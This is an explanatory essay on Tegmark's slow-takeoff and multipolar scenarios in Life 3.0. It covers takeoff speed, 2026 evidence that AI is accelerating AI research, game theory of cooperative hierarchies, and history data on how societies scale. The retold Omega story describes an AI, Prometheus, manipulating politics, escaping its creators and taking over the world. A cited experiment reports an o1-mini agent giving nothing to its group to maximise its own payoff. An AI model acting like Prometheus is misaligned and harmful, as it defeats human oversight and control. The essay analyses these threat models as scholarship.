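# Max Tegmark's slow-takeoff and multipolar scenarios in Life 3.0

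## What does the chapter describe, and what would make a takeoff slow?

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2017 book by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Tegmark classifies life by what it can redesign. Bacteria change only by evolving, while humans can also rewrite their "software" by learning. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign its hardware too, and chapter 4 is about how it might begin. The chapter starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human, and asks how it might become superintelligence, AI far beyond human level across the board. Most of the chapter assumes that this happens very quickly. In a few pages headed "Slow Takeoff and Multipolar Scenarios"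 (about pp. 149–155 of the 2017 Knopf edition), Tegmark drops that assumption.

### The Omega story

Life 3.0 opens with a story of a fast takeoff, which chapter 4 takes up again. A secret team inside a company, the Omegas, builds an AI named Prometheus whose best skill is programming other AI systems. Prometheus improves itself until it can do much of the work on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online market where people do small tasks for pay, and the team's money doubles every eight hours. The Omegas then sell machine-made films, build technology and news businesses, use their media to shift politics in country after country, and eventually run the world. Tegmark also imagines Prometheus escaping from the team and taking over by itself, even faster.

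Tegmark points out that all these variants have a fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome. Takeoff is the passage from below-human to vastly superhuman AI, and in the Omega story it takes days. (The takeover lasts years, but only because the Omegas hold Prometheus back for fear of losing it.) A unipolar world has one controlling power, and a multipolar world has several. Renowned researchers disagree about both the speed and the outcome, and Tegmark takes no side, concluding that "we simply don't know yet". Later in the chapter he adds that for every scenario in it, he knows at least one well-respected AI researcher who considers it a real possibility. That is a decent reason not to rule out any of the scenarios, though it doesn't show how likely each one is.

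Much of the chapter's vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton. The agency could be an AI, a dictator or an elected world government. A few days of rapid progress give the Omegas what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Like Bostrom, Tegmark thinks a slower takeoff would make such a lead harder to get, and so make many competing powers more likely.

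Bostrom and Tegmark define a "slow" takeoff differently. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Tegmark has only two categories, a fast takeoff that takes days and a slow one that takes "years or decades", so a takeoff of several months fits neither. A five-year takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Tegmark's.

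### What sets the speed

Tegmark puts the mechanics in the chapter's closing discussion, "What Will Actually Happen?", and takes them from Bostrom as well. Two quantities matter. Optimization power is the amount of quality effort that goes into making the AI smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress. Bostrom's relation between them is a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

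While humans do the work, optimization power grows about as fast as a company can hire. Once the AI does most of the work, optimization power depends mainly on the AI's own capability, so each improvement speeds up the next. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability then grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its current level, and doubles at regular intervals. Tegmark compares this to a population that has more births as it grows, and to plutonium, where neutrons split atoms and so release more neutrons. When machine intelligence grows this way, it is called an intelligence explosion.

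An intelligence explosion can still be slow if each doubling of capability takes a long time. Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024. If each takes eight hours, as it did for the Omegas' money, all ten take 80 hours, or 3.3 days. If each takes a year, all ten take a decade, which is enough time for a country to hold two or three elections.

The speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether recalcitrance stays constant. If further progress becomes twice as hard each time the AI becomes twice as capable, effort and difficulty cancel, and capability grows linearly. The first doubling takes eight hours, the next sixteen, and the one after that thirty-two. Ten doublings take 8,184 hours, or about eleven months, compared with 3.3 days at constant difficulty. If the first doubling took a year, all ten would take 1,023 years. If difficulty instead falls as the AI gets smarter, each doubling takes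 less time than the last. Tegmark leaves both possibilities open, reporting that Bostrom has arguments for recalcitrance either rising or falling near human level. He is far more confident that optimization power will grow rapidly beyond human level, which he calls "overwhelmingly likely", so on his account most of the uncertainty about takeoff speed comes from recalcitrance.

Part of that difficulty is the wait for new hardware. New software can take seconds, minutes or hours to write, while new hardware can take months or years to make and install. An AI that can keep improving by rewriting its code may therefore take off in days, whereas one that needs a new generation of chips for each step has to wait for factories. The Omegas avoid the wait because they have what Bostrom calls a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than their software can yet use well. They bought a great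 deal of hardware to make up for a poor first version of Prometheus, and later versions make better use of it. They also have a content overhang, because much of the internet's data is already on disk and Prometheus can learn from it as soon as it is capable enough.

Without spare hardware and spare data, the same AI, with the same talent for programming, would have a slow takeoff. This is probably the most useful part of the discussion for a reader trying to guess which kind of takeoff the world will get, because people can check it by asking how much better the best AI could get using existing hardware.

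### The cost threshold

Human-level AI does not start an intelligence explosion as soon as it is built. Tegmark gives the example of an AGI that runs on rented cloud computers and costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work. It would make headlines, but nobody would use it to improve itself, because human programmers could do the same job for a tiny fraction of the money. The programmers would keep improving it, gradually cutting the price to $100,000 an hour, then $10,000, and eventually $1. At some point during this decline, an hour of the AI's work would cost far less than an hour of a programmer's time, and the AI would take over the work of improving itself.

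If programmers cost $100 an hour, a research budget of $1 million buys 10,000 hours of their work, or about five people for a year.

| Price of one hour of AI work | Hours of AI work for $1 million | Compared with programmers at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | a tenth as much work |
| $100 | 10,000 | the same |
| $10 | 100,000 | ten times as much |

At $1,000 an hour, the company would be foolish to switch. At $100 it is indifferent, and at $99 it gains only one per cent, too little for an explosion. At $10 a million dollars buys the equivalent of fifty people for a year, and at $1 it buys the equivalent of five hundred. If the extra work cuts the price further, the next million buys even more work, which can cut the price again.

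The example includes a long, slow stretch. If human engineers halved the price every year, it would take a little over thirteen years to fall from $1 million to $100, and the machines would contribute nothing during that time. Competitors and governments could watch the price fall. The table makes what happens below $100 look more certain than it is, because it counts only hours of labour. Researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and a company with ten times the labour does not automatically have ten times the computers.

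Forecasters have since defined the threshold in a way that is easier to observe. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition implicitly includes price, since a company would not make that choice if the AI cost $1 million an hour. But the test is weaker than Tegmark's, because an AI might meet it while the company still keeps every engineer, if engineers and AI together do better than either alone. In Tegmark's example, the humans have become an expense worth cutting.

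### Takeoff speed in late 2026

AI now does much of the programming at the companies that build it, but people still direct the work. AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on self-improving AI. Only 11.9% of requests to merge a change into the shared code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The commentary counts the other 88.1% as work that still needs people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite core parts. This cut-off is crude, because it groups changes that took three short messages with changes that an engineer half rewrote, but people were involved in both.

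It is harder to tell whether the laboratory is moving faster as a result. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview that the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a significant factor in the laboratory's improved standing (Faridi, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). AI helps design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), which also notes that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the process runs on its own.

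These two statements may not conflict. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but frequent releases don't necessarily mean rapid gains in capability. AI may also be helping to maintain the old pace as progress gets harder, in which case it would be a major factor without producing any visible acceleration.

The evidence for a real speed-up comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining performance data, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026) summarises METR's findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*: on well-defined tasks Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and AI assistance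 accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Some acceleration looks well supported, but its size is much less certain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the part of the case that persuaded METR.

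Suppose that the factor is two. How much extra research labour does that take? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps, and the answer doubles as a lesson in recalcitrance. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference, so software progress must run more than twice as fast. She takes a range of two to three times.
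2. Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes with the square root of labour, and a speed-up of two to three needs labour to speed up by four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Holding the new pace therefore takes a growing amount of help, and after several months of it the necessary speed-up might be around ten.

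When asked informally, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve. Cotra stresses that her estimate of ten is uncertain, and self-reports may well be too high, so the agreement between the two numbers deserves only modest weight.

Her second step also changes how to read the cost table. When the price of AI work drops from $100 to $10, the same budget buys ten times the labour, but without more computers for experiments, the rate of discovery rises only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. On these assumptions Tegmark's loop still closes, but the growth is a good deal less explosive than one would expect from the hours alone.

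People who expect a slow takeoff think that the loop will depend on steps AI cannot speed up. The commentary in Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Training a large model takes months, and building new data centres takes years. If waits that AI could not shorten filled half the time between one model and the next, even instantaneous research would only double the pace. The commentary also predicts that the easy discoveries will run out, so that self-improvement goes fast at first and then levels off. Tegmark's distinction between software and hardware follows the same logic. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop a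 further acceleration. That evidence covers roughly the next year, so it does not rule out a limit that takes effect after two more years of growth.

Observers have disagreed about what AI's growing role in research means, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025. Some see it as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way, which could bring a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The second view has become harder to hold, at least for Anthropic.

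The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole team of human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give central dates for the automated researcher ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The METR report is their largest single source of evidence, so its weaknesses also affect their forecasts.

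Even these forecasts do not describe a fast takeoff in Tegmark's sense. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) recall that *AI 2027* had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. A year is far longer than Tegmark's "days" and at the very short end of his "years or decades". In February 2026 they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the same transition would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Tegmark would still count a takeoff lasting several years as slow, however abrupt it might feel to a legislature. He also counts from below-human AI, so by his definition the takeoff has arguably been going on for years already, whereas Bostrom counts from roughly human level, so by his definition it may have hardly begun.

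The speed of a takeoff also depends partly on what people decide. Tegmark ends the chapter by calling it a mistake to ask passively what will happen, and the AI Futures Project makes its forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a slowdown on 30 November 2026. Under his proposed law, companies could not use a breakthrough model to develop the next one until 60 to 90 days after training it. If each generation of models doubled capability, the waiting periods for ten generations would total 600 to 900 days, and the 3.3-day climb in the Omega story would take at least a year and a half.

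## Why does Tegmark expect intelligent life to form hierarchies of cooperation?

If a takeoff is slow enough for several powers to have advanced AI, those powers will need some way of living together. Tegmark asks whether life is naturally unipolar or multipolar, and answers that after 13.8 billion years it seems to be both (chapter 4, about pp. 150–152). No single power controls everything, but life forms hierarchies of cooperation, in which members cede some power to a higher level. Cells form bodies and leave some decisions to a brain. People form tribes, companies and nations, and give up some power to a chief, a boss or a government. Some of those groups then join larger ones, such as airline alliances or the European Union. Tegmark later argues that better technology lets these hierarchies grow.

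Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes a similar idea from biology, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's list of eight "major evolutionary transitions". Typically, units that once reproduced alone merge into something that can reproduce only as a whole. But the older forms of life often survive alongside the new ones. Bacteria are still everywhere, and most insects don't live in colonies. The same work describes the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who share resources readily and have no social hierarchy. Tegmark's pattern is real, but a list of bodies, companies and nations leaves out the organisms and societies that have done well without joining a hierarchy.

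### Why cheats matter

Tegmark's explanation comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He says cooperation lasts where it is a Nash equilibrium, which he defines as a situation where any party "would be worse off if they altered their strategy". This describes a strict Nash equilibrium; the usual definition requires only that no party would gain by changing its strategy alone, so a party might do equally well by changing.

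Large groups have trouble reaching such an equilibrium because each member can benefit from cooperation without contributing. Tegmark's solution is a higher level in the hierarchy that can punish cheats. For example, people may all benefit from a government that enforces laws, and cells from an immune system that kills any cell that turns cancerous or releases viruses.

In what economists call a public goods game, for example, ten people hold 10 units each. Whatever they put into a common pool triples, and all ten share the result equally, including anyone who gave nothing. If everyone gives everything, the pool grows to 300 and each person ends with 30, compared with 10 if nobody gives. But a lone cheat keeps his 10 and still gets a tenth of 270, so he ends with 37.

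Each unit a person gives returns only 0.3 to that person, so giving all ten leaves the giver 7 units worse off, whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for nobody to give, even though each person would end up with 30 units if everyone gave and only 10 if nobody did.

If an enforcer now taxes everyone 2 and fines cheats 9, giving becomes the better choice, because the fine is larger than the 7 that a cheat saves.

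| Rules | Each person's total if all give | A lone cheat's total |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 30 | 37 |
| Tax of 2, fine of 9 | 28 | 26 |
| Tax of 20, fine of 9 | 10 | 8 |

If the fine were exactly 7 and the tax 2, a giver and a cheat would both end with 28. Giving would still be an equilibrium in the usual sense, but not in Tegmark's stricter sense.

In the last row of the table, where the tax is 20, people who give are no better off than if they had never cooperated, yet giving is exactly as stable as it was at a tax of 2. Givers and cheats both pay the tax, so it has no effect on the choice between giving and cheating. The stability of a hierarchy therefore doesn't show that it is good for its members. Tegmark would presumably agree, since he uses North Korea as an example of a hierarchy.

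### How hierarchies differ

Tegmark says that a complex world has many possible equilibria, and that some of the resulting hierarchies are more authoritarian than others. One difference is whether members can leave. Most employees can, religious cults strongly discourage it, and the citizens of North Korea and the cells of a human body cannot. In the example, anyone who could leave with 10 units would do so once the tax rose above 20. If nobody can leave, the enforcer can raise the tax to 30, which takes everything the givers have, and cheating would still leave them worse off.

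Some hierarchies rely mainly on threats and fear, and others rely mainly on benefits. An enforcer could replace the fine with a reward by taxing everyone 9 and paying 9 back to each giver. Givers would then end with 30 and a lone cheat with 28, so the incentive to give would be the same as with the fine. But the enforcer would have to collect and pay out 90 units every round, whereas a fine costs almost nothing if the threat works and nobody cheats.

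Members of some hierarchies can influence the levels above them by voting, while members of others can only persuade or pass on information. A vote would let the ten people cut a tax of 20 without overthrowing anyone.

### Revolts need more than one rebel

Tegmark adds that the equilibrium must also hold between levels of the hierarchy. If a government gives its citizens too little in return for obedience, they may change their strategy and overthrow it. This is reasonable, but it goes beyond Nash equilibrium, since the concept covers only what happens when one party changes its strategy and everyone else keeps theirs. One citizen can rarely overthrow a government, so even a hated regime counts as stable as long as anyone who rebels alone is imprisoned.

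Suppose the enforcer who charges 20 can take everything from anyone who refuses to pay, but loses all power if all ten refuse at once. Anyone who refuses alone ends with nothing, which is worse than the 10 left after paying, so everyone pays. If all ten refuse together and keep contributing to the pool, each has 30.

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a stricter test in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change strategies together and make every member better off while everyone else keeps the same strategy. The enforcer who charges 20 fails this test, and so does the one who charges 2, because ten people who could trust each other to give would rather have 30 than 28. Aumann's test is very hard to pass because it counts any joint plan that would benefit the group, even one its members would immediately break.

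Coalition-proof equilibrium is a compromise between the two. It assumes that people can talk freely but cannot make binding promises, so it counts only joint plans that the rebels would stick to. Without the enforcer, each of the ten gains 7 by keeping his units, so cooperation collapses until everyone has 10. People who pay a tax of 2 would fall from 28 to 10 if they revolted, so they tolerate the enforcer. At a tax of 20 they would gain nothing by revolting, and at 21 they would be better off revolting even though cooperation collapses afterwards.

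Whether the rebels have a replacement ready also matters. If the ten can agree on a new enforcer who charges 2, each ends with 28, and nobody gains by breaking that agreement alone. A bad government may therefore be quite safe while its opponents disagree about who should come next. This explains Tegmark's point about overthrow better than his definition does. On this account, stability depends on both how well people can organise and how much the government provides.

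### Cells have less to bargain over

The human body is Tegmark's most impressive example of cooperation, but probably the least useful for understanding states. Almost all the cells in a body descend from a single cell and carry the same genes. Natural selection favours a gene for helping others if the benefit to them, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. In the ten-person example, the giver loses 7 and the other nine gain 27 between them. If the payoffs were offspring, selection would favour giving whenever relatedness exceeded 7 ÷ 27, or about 0.26. Genetically identical cells have a relatedness of 1, so they need no enforcer.

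Actual bodies seem to have begun this way. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that the first many-celled organisms were small groups of clones with no conflict to resolve. Policing became important later, when bodies had more cells and therefore more mutations that could cause cancer. So the immune system may keep a large body stable, but it doesn't explain why cells started cooperating.

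Even slightly lower relatedness can cause trouble. Some slime moulds live as separate cells and gather into a many-celled body to spread their spores. In one species, the cells that gather have an average relatedness of 0.98, according to Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, and selfish traits can still spread. Complex bodies with several types of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that grow by cell division from related cells. (There are exceptions to the tidy picture here too. Some flatworms reproduce by splitting in two, without returning to a single cell, and laboratories have kept them going like this for decades.)

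Unlike the cells in a body, states and companies don't share genes, so they have to negotiate over issues that never arose between cells. Even in biology, members of a group sometimes police each other instead of being policed from above. Bourke describes how workers in many ant, bee and wasp colonies stop each other from reproducing.

### Cooperation without a higher power

People can also police themselves. Suppose the ten play the same game repeatedly without an enforcer, and everyone gives until somebody cheats, then nobody gives again. A cheater gains 7 once but loses 20 in every later round, so giving is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least about 26%. Results called folk theorems generalise this: if players care enough about the future, repeated play can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs that leaves each of them better off than they could guarantee for themselves.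 That fits Tegmark's remark about the abundance of equilibria, but it weakens his case for needing a higher level. In practice, though, everyone must notice the cheating, and a single mistake can end cooperation for good.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real communities that avoid this fate. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes people who share pastures, fisheries or irrigation water and who make their own rules, monitor each other and punish offenders. *Punishment*, an article on the different uses of punishment, reports from Ostrom's work that many small societies pay for this monitoring by letting those who catch a cheat keep part of the fine.

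*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) provides the best-known laboratory evidence that people will punish cheats at their own expense. In the experiment, 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute to a shared pool, and every token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. All the students played ten rounds with the option to punish each other and ten without it. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth, and the punisher paid between 1 token for one point and 30 for ten. A purely selfish player would never punish, so standard theory predicts that the option will make no difference.

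In groups that stayed together, punishment raised average giving from 7.5 tokens to 17.0. By the last round, the average was 3.2 without punishment and 18.2 with it, and 82.5% of students gave everything they had when punishment was possible. Giving also rose, from 3.7 to 11.5, when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that punishers could expect little future benefit. In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it, but by the final round, groups that stayed together earned about 20% more.

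The threat of punishment does sustain cooperation, as Tegmark says, but these students had no government to impose it. They were angry enough to punish free riders themselves. However, the experiment lasted about two hours with four people in a group, and a nation of millions can't rely on everyone seeing what everyone else gives.

### When people hand over the power to punish

In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) tested Tegmark's mechanism much more directly. They put 350 people into groups of five for 20 rounds and made punishment weak. One unit spent removed only one unit from the target, whereas in Zurich a first point typically removed two or three tokens. Under the weaker 2016 conditions, ordinary peer punishment failed and giving declined.

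In other groups, players could transfer their punishing power to someone else. A player who received one other person's full power could remove two units for each unit spent. These groups sustained cooperation, mainly because people who gave but didn't like punishing transferred their power to people who did. The experimenters then imposed the same sequence of transfers on new groups that had no say in them. Cooperation declined in the new groups, and the decline did not differ significantly from that in groups without transfers.

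This is good evidence that ceding power upward can work, but only when people can choose whom to empower, and even then it sometimes fails. Contributions rose in 17 of the 27 groups that could choose and fell in the other ten, which were less successful at concentrating power in someone who reliably punished free riders. The powerful players also earned less than average, so they were not collecting anything like a tax of 20.

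Results from other experiments differ on how much a central punisher adds. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, found that central punishment ended the frequent punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people by how cooperative they were and gave them an institution with rules, monitoring and sanctions based on Ostrom's work. Groups of uncooperative people gave generously when the experimenters imposed the institution with high punishments, but failed when they had to develop it by voting. This is evidence against treating the success of voluntary transfers as a general rule. Perhaps a group needs some cooperative members before it can choose a good enforcer.

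*Punishment* reports an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders improved cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, and not if they profited from punishing.

### AI agents in the same games

Tegmark applies his argument to any entity that processes information, so AI agents should be a good test of it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language-model agents play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, an agent first chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target one. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone gave everything, and 40 if nobody gave.

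The table compares four of the models with human players in an earlier experiment of the same kind.

| Players | Average tokens given | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

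Llama cooperated as well as people did while hardly punishing anyone. The o3-mini agents always chose the group with sanctions but still gave only about half their tokens, so the option to punish doesn't produce cooperation by itself. The two models at the bottom are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and o1-mini often justified giving nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

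It is also unclear how much such agents respond to incentives. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that small Qwen 2.5 models kept giving in an announced last round. An equilibrium argument doesn't explain this cooperation, because a calculating player would have nothing left to lose by cheating in that round.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, came closer to Tegmark's hierarchy by giving one agent in a group of five the power to punish and reward the rest. Letting the agents talk to each other raised the model Grok's cooperation rate from 16% to 95%, and adding a manager raised it to 100%. Groups of five different models, which could talk with or without a manager, give a fairer comparison. In these groups, an elected manager helped mainly when there was an uncooperative member. With a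 manager, agents gave something at least 99% of the time in every mix. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen, the least cooperative model, and barely changed in the one that didn't.

The agents almost never replaced a manager. Single-model groups kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in only 4 of 48. Votes against the manager were split among several challengers, so the incumbent won with less than full support. Rebels have the same problem when they can't agree on a successor. However, most of these groups were cooperating almost perfectly, so the voters may have had little reason to change managers.

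## How do communication and transport technology change the size of a hierarchy?

The enforcer in the public goods game always knew who had cheated and could always collect the fine. Detecting cheats and collecting fines get harder with distance, but Tegmark argues that technology keeps increasing the distance over which both are possible (chapter 4, about pp. 152–154). Better transport makes distant cooperation more valuable because people can exchange goods over longer distances, and better communication makes that cooperation easier to organise.

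Better transport or better communication alone may not be enough to enlarge a hierarchy. Suppose two towns would gain 10 units a year by swapping salt for grain, but hauling the goods costs 12. A new road cuts that cost to 4, which leaves a gain of 6. If sending messengers and settling disputes costs 8, the towns still have no reason to set up a joint market. Once better communication cuts that cost to 1, they come out 5 ahead.

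Tegmark applies this to the whole history of life. Cells that could signal to their neighbours formed small bodies. Circulatory systems, which carry materials, and nervous systems, which carry messages, made large animals possible. Language let people organise villages, and further advances led to the empires of antiquity. He calls globalisation "merely the latest example" of this trend. He thinks members usually keep much of their autonomy as the structure above them grows, though he mentions commentators who think they also become more alike and easier to replace.

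Tegmark writes that some technologies, such as surveillance, give the higher levels of a hierarchy more power over their subordinates, while others, such as cryptography, a free online press and online education, empower individuals. In the game, a cheat saves 7 units, so an enforcer who catches every cheat needs a fine of just over 7, and one who catches only half of them needs a fine of more than 14. Surveillance therefore lets a government keep order with lighter penalties. It also makes a revolt harder, because people who want to refuse a tax together must first find each other, which encrypted messages help them do. Tegmark doesn't estimate which effect is stronger.

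### Ten thousand years of data

Historians can test part of this with Seshat, a database of past societies. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) used it to study 285 societies in 30 regions, from the first farmers to just before the industrial revolution. Larger societies tend to have more writing, money and government, so a single measure of overall complexity captures 77% of the variation. Shin and colleagues used the remaining variation to study whether size or information processing was growing faster at each level of complexity.

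They found three phases. Societies first grow mainly in population and territory. At what Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, writing, texts and money start to develop faster than size. Past an Information Threshold, size takes the lead again. Japan's Kansai region was just short of the second threshold around AD 400 and had passed it by 500, when its rulers were preparing to register commoners and control them directly. Within another century the region had a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and a law code, and its dominant clan had greatly expanded its territory. (The same records that made a larger state possible were also an early form of surveillance.)

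This supports Tegmark only in part, because better information did not start the growth, though a lack of it may have held growth back later. The Americas offer some support for his point about transport. Few societies there crossed the Scale Threshold, and Shin and colleagues suspect this was because they had hardly any animals able to carry people or heavy loads. The exception in their sample was the Inca, who had llamas. However, the Inca also passed the Information Threshold without writing, keeping records on knotted cords, so the threshold is far from strict. The sample leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, and the three phases come mainly from reading graphs, which can show the order of events but not their causes.

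Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested causes more directly. Using 373 societies from the same database, they asked which of 17 factors in one century predicted a society's size, levels of hierarchy and specialisation of government in the next, controlling for the earlier values of those outcomes. The spread of iron and cavalry was by far the best predictor. Productive farming, a long history of farming and other military technology also helped predict the outcomes. Information systems, infrastructure, markets and money had no statistically significant effect on any of the three.

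In the fitted equation, the arrival of iron and cavalry adds 0.32 to a society's score for size, where each point means a tenfold increase. This roughly doubles the society's expected size after one century, and the effect builds over the following centuries. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of around 3 million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry appeared. The Aztecs, who had to move troops and supplies on foot, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres.

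Horses were used for transport as well as war, so these results fit Tegmark's claim that transport enlarges hierarchies. But they don't fit his explanation very well. He stresses the mutual benefit of moving goods, whereas in Turchin and colleagues' account states grew because armies could reach further and poorly organised neighbours did not survive.

Communication may still matter in ways this test would miss. The test works in steps of a century, and Turchin and colleagues think that money and infrastructure probably help to maintain large states even if they don't create them. Communication may also act indirectly, through military technology. *Rise of the war machines*, another analysis of Seshat, found that this technology advanced faster in regions with better connections to each other. These studies aren't independent checks on each other, because they use the same database. *Cliodynamics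 in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative history, counted eight quantitative works on social complexity, and six of them draw on Seshat.

The general direction of the trend is better established than its causes. Societies have shrunk and collapsed many times, but increases in complexity appear to be more common than decreases, according to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*. It is less clear whether the trend continues without limit. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, suggest that crossing the Information Threshold allows more or less unlimited growth in scale. Yet Turchin and colleagues report that after the rise of cavalry the largest empires stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder, so writing alone was not enough to make them larger.

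### Why there are more countries than in 1946

Transport and communication have improved enormously since the Second World War, yet the number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002 (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004, *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*). Anyone who expects better technology to produce ever larger states has to explain this increase.

Their own explanation is a trade-off. A large country can spread the cost of an army or a legal system over more taxpayers, and it has a large home market. But it also has more people who disagree about what the government should do. Open trade makes the home market less important, because a small country can sell to everyone else's. In their model, the market available to a country depends on its share of the world, *s*, and on openness, which runs from 0 (no foreign trade) to 1 (no barriers at all):

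available market = *s* + (1 − *s*) × openness

| Openness | Country with 1% of the world | Country with 20% of the world | Advantage of the larger country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 20 times |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 28% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | none |

A region that secedes gives up a great deal in the first row and very little in the third. Accordingly, Alesina and Spolaore (1997) derive in *On the Number and Size of Nations* that economic integration increases the number of countries, and that democratisation also leads to secessions. In *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg found historical support for the trade result. They found that the benefits of size depend on openness, and that the trade regime has influenced when new states form.

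Trade only partly explains the growth in the number of countries. Many of the new countries came out of colonial empires or the Soviet Union, and E-International Relations' *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?* also credits democracy and military alliances, which make it cheaper for a small country to defend itself. Real openness is also well below 1. Canadian provinces trade far more with each other than with the United States, despite a free trade agreement, according to the same article.

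Tegmark could reply, with good reason, that his trend is about coordination, not the size of countries. Catalonia may need Madrid less because the European Union now does some of what the Spanish government used to do, so the hierarchy has gained a level at the top while pressure grows to divide the level below. But if the trend is about coordination, globalisation is weak evidence for a coming world government, since people can coordinate across the whole planet without one.

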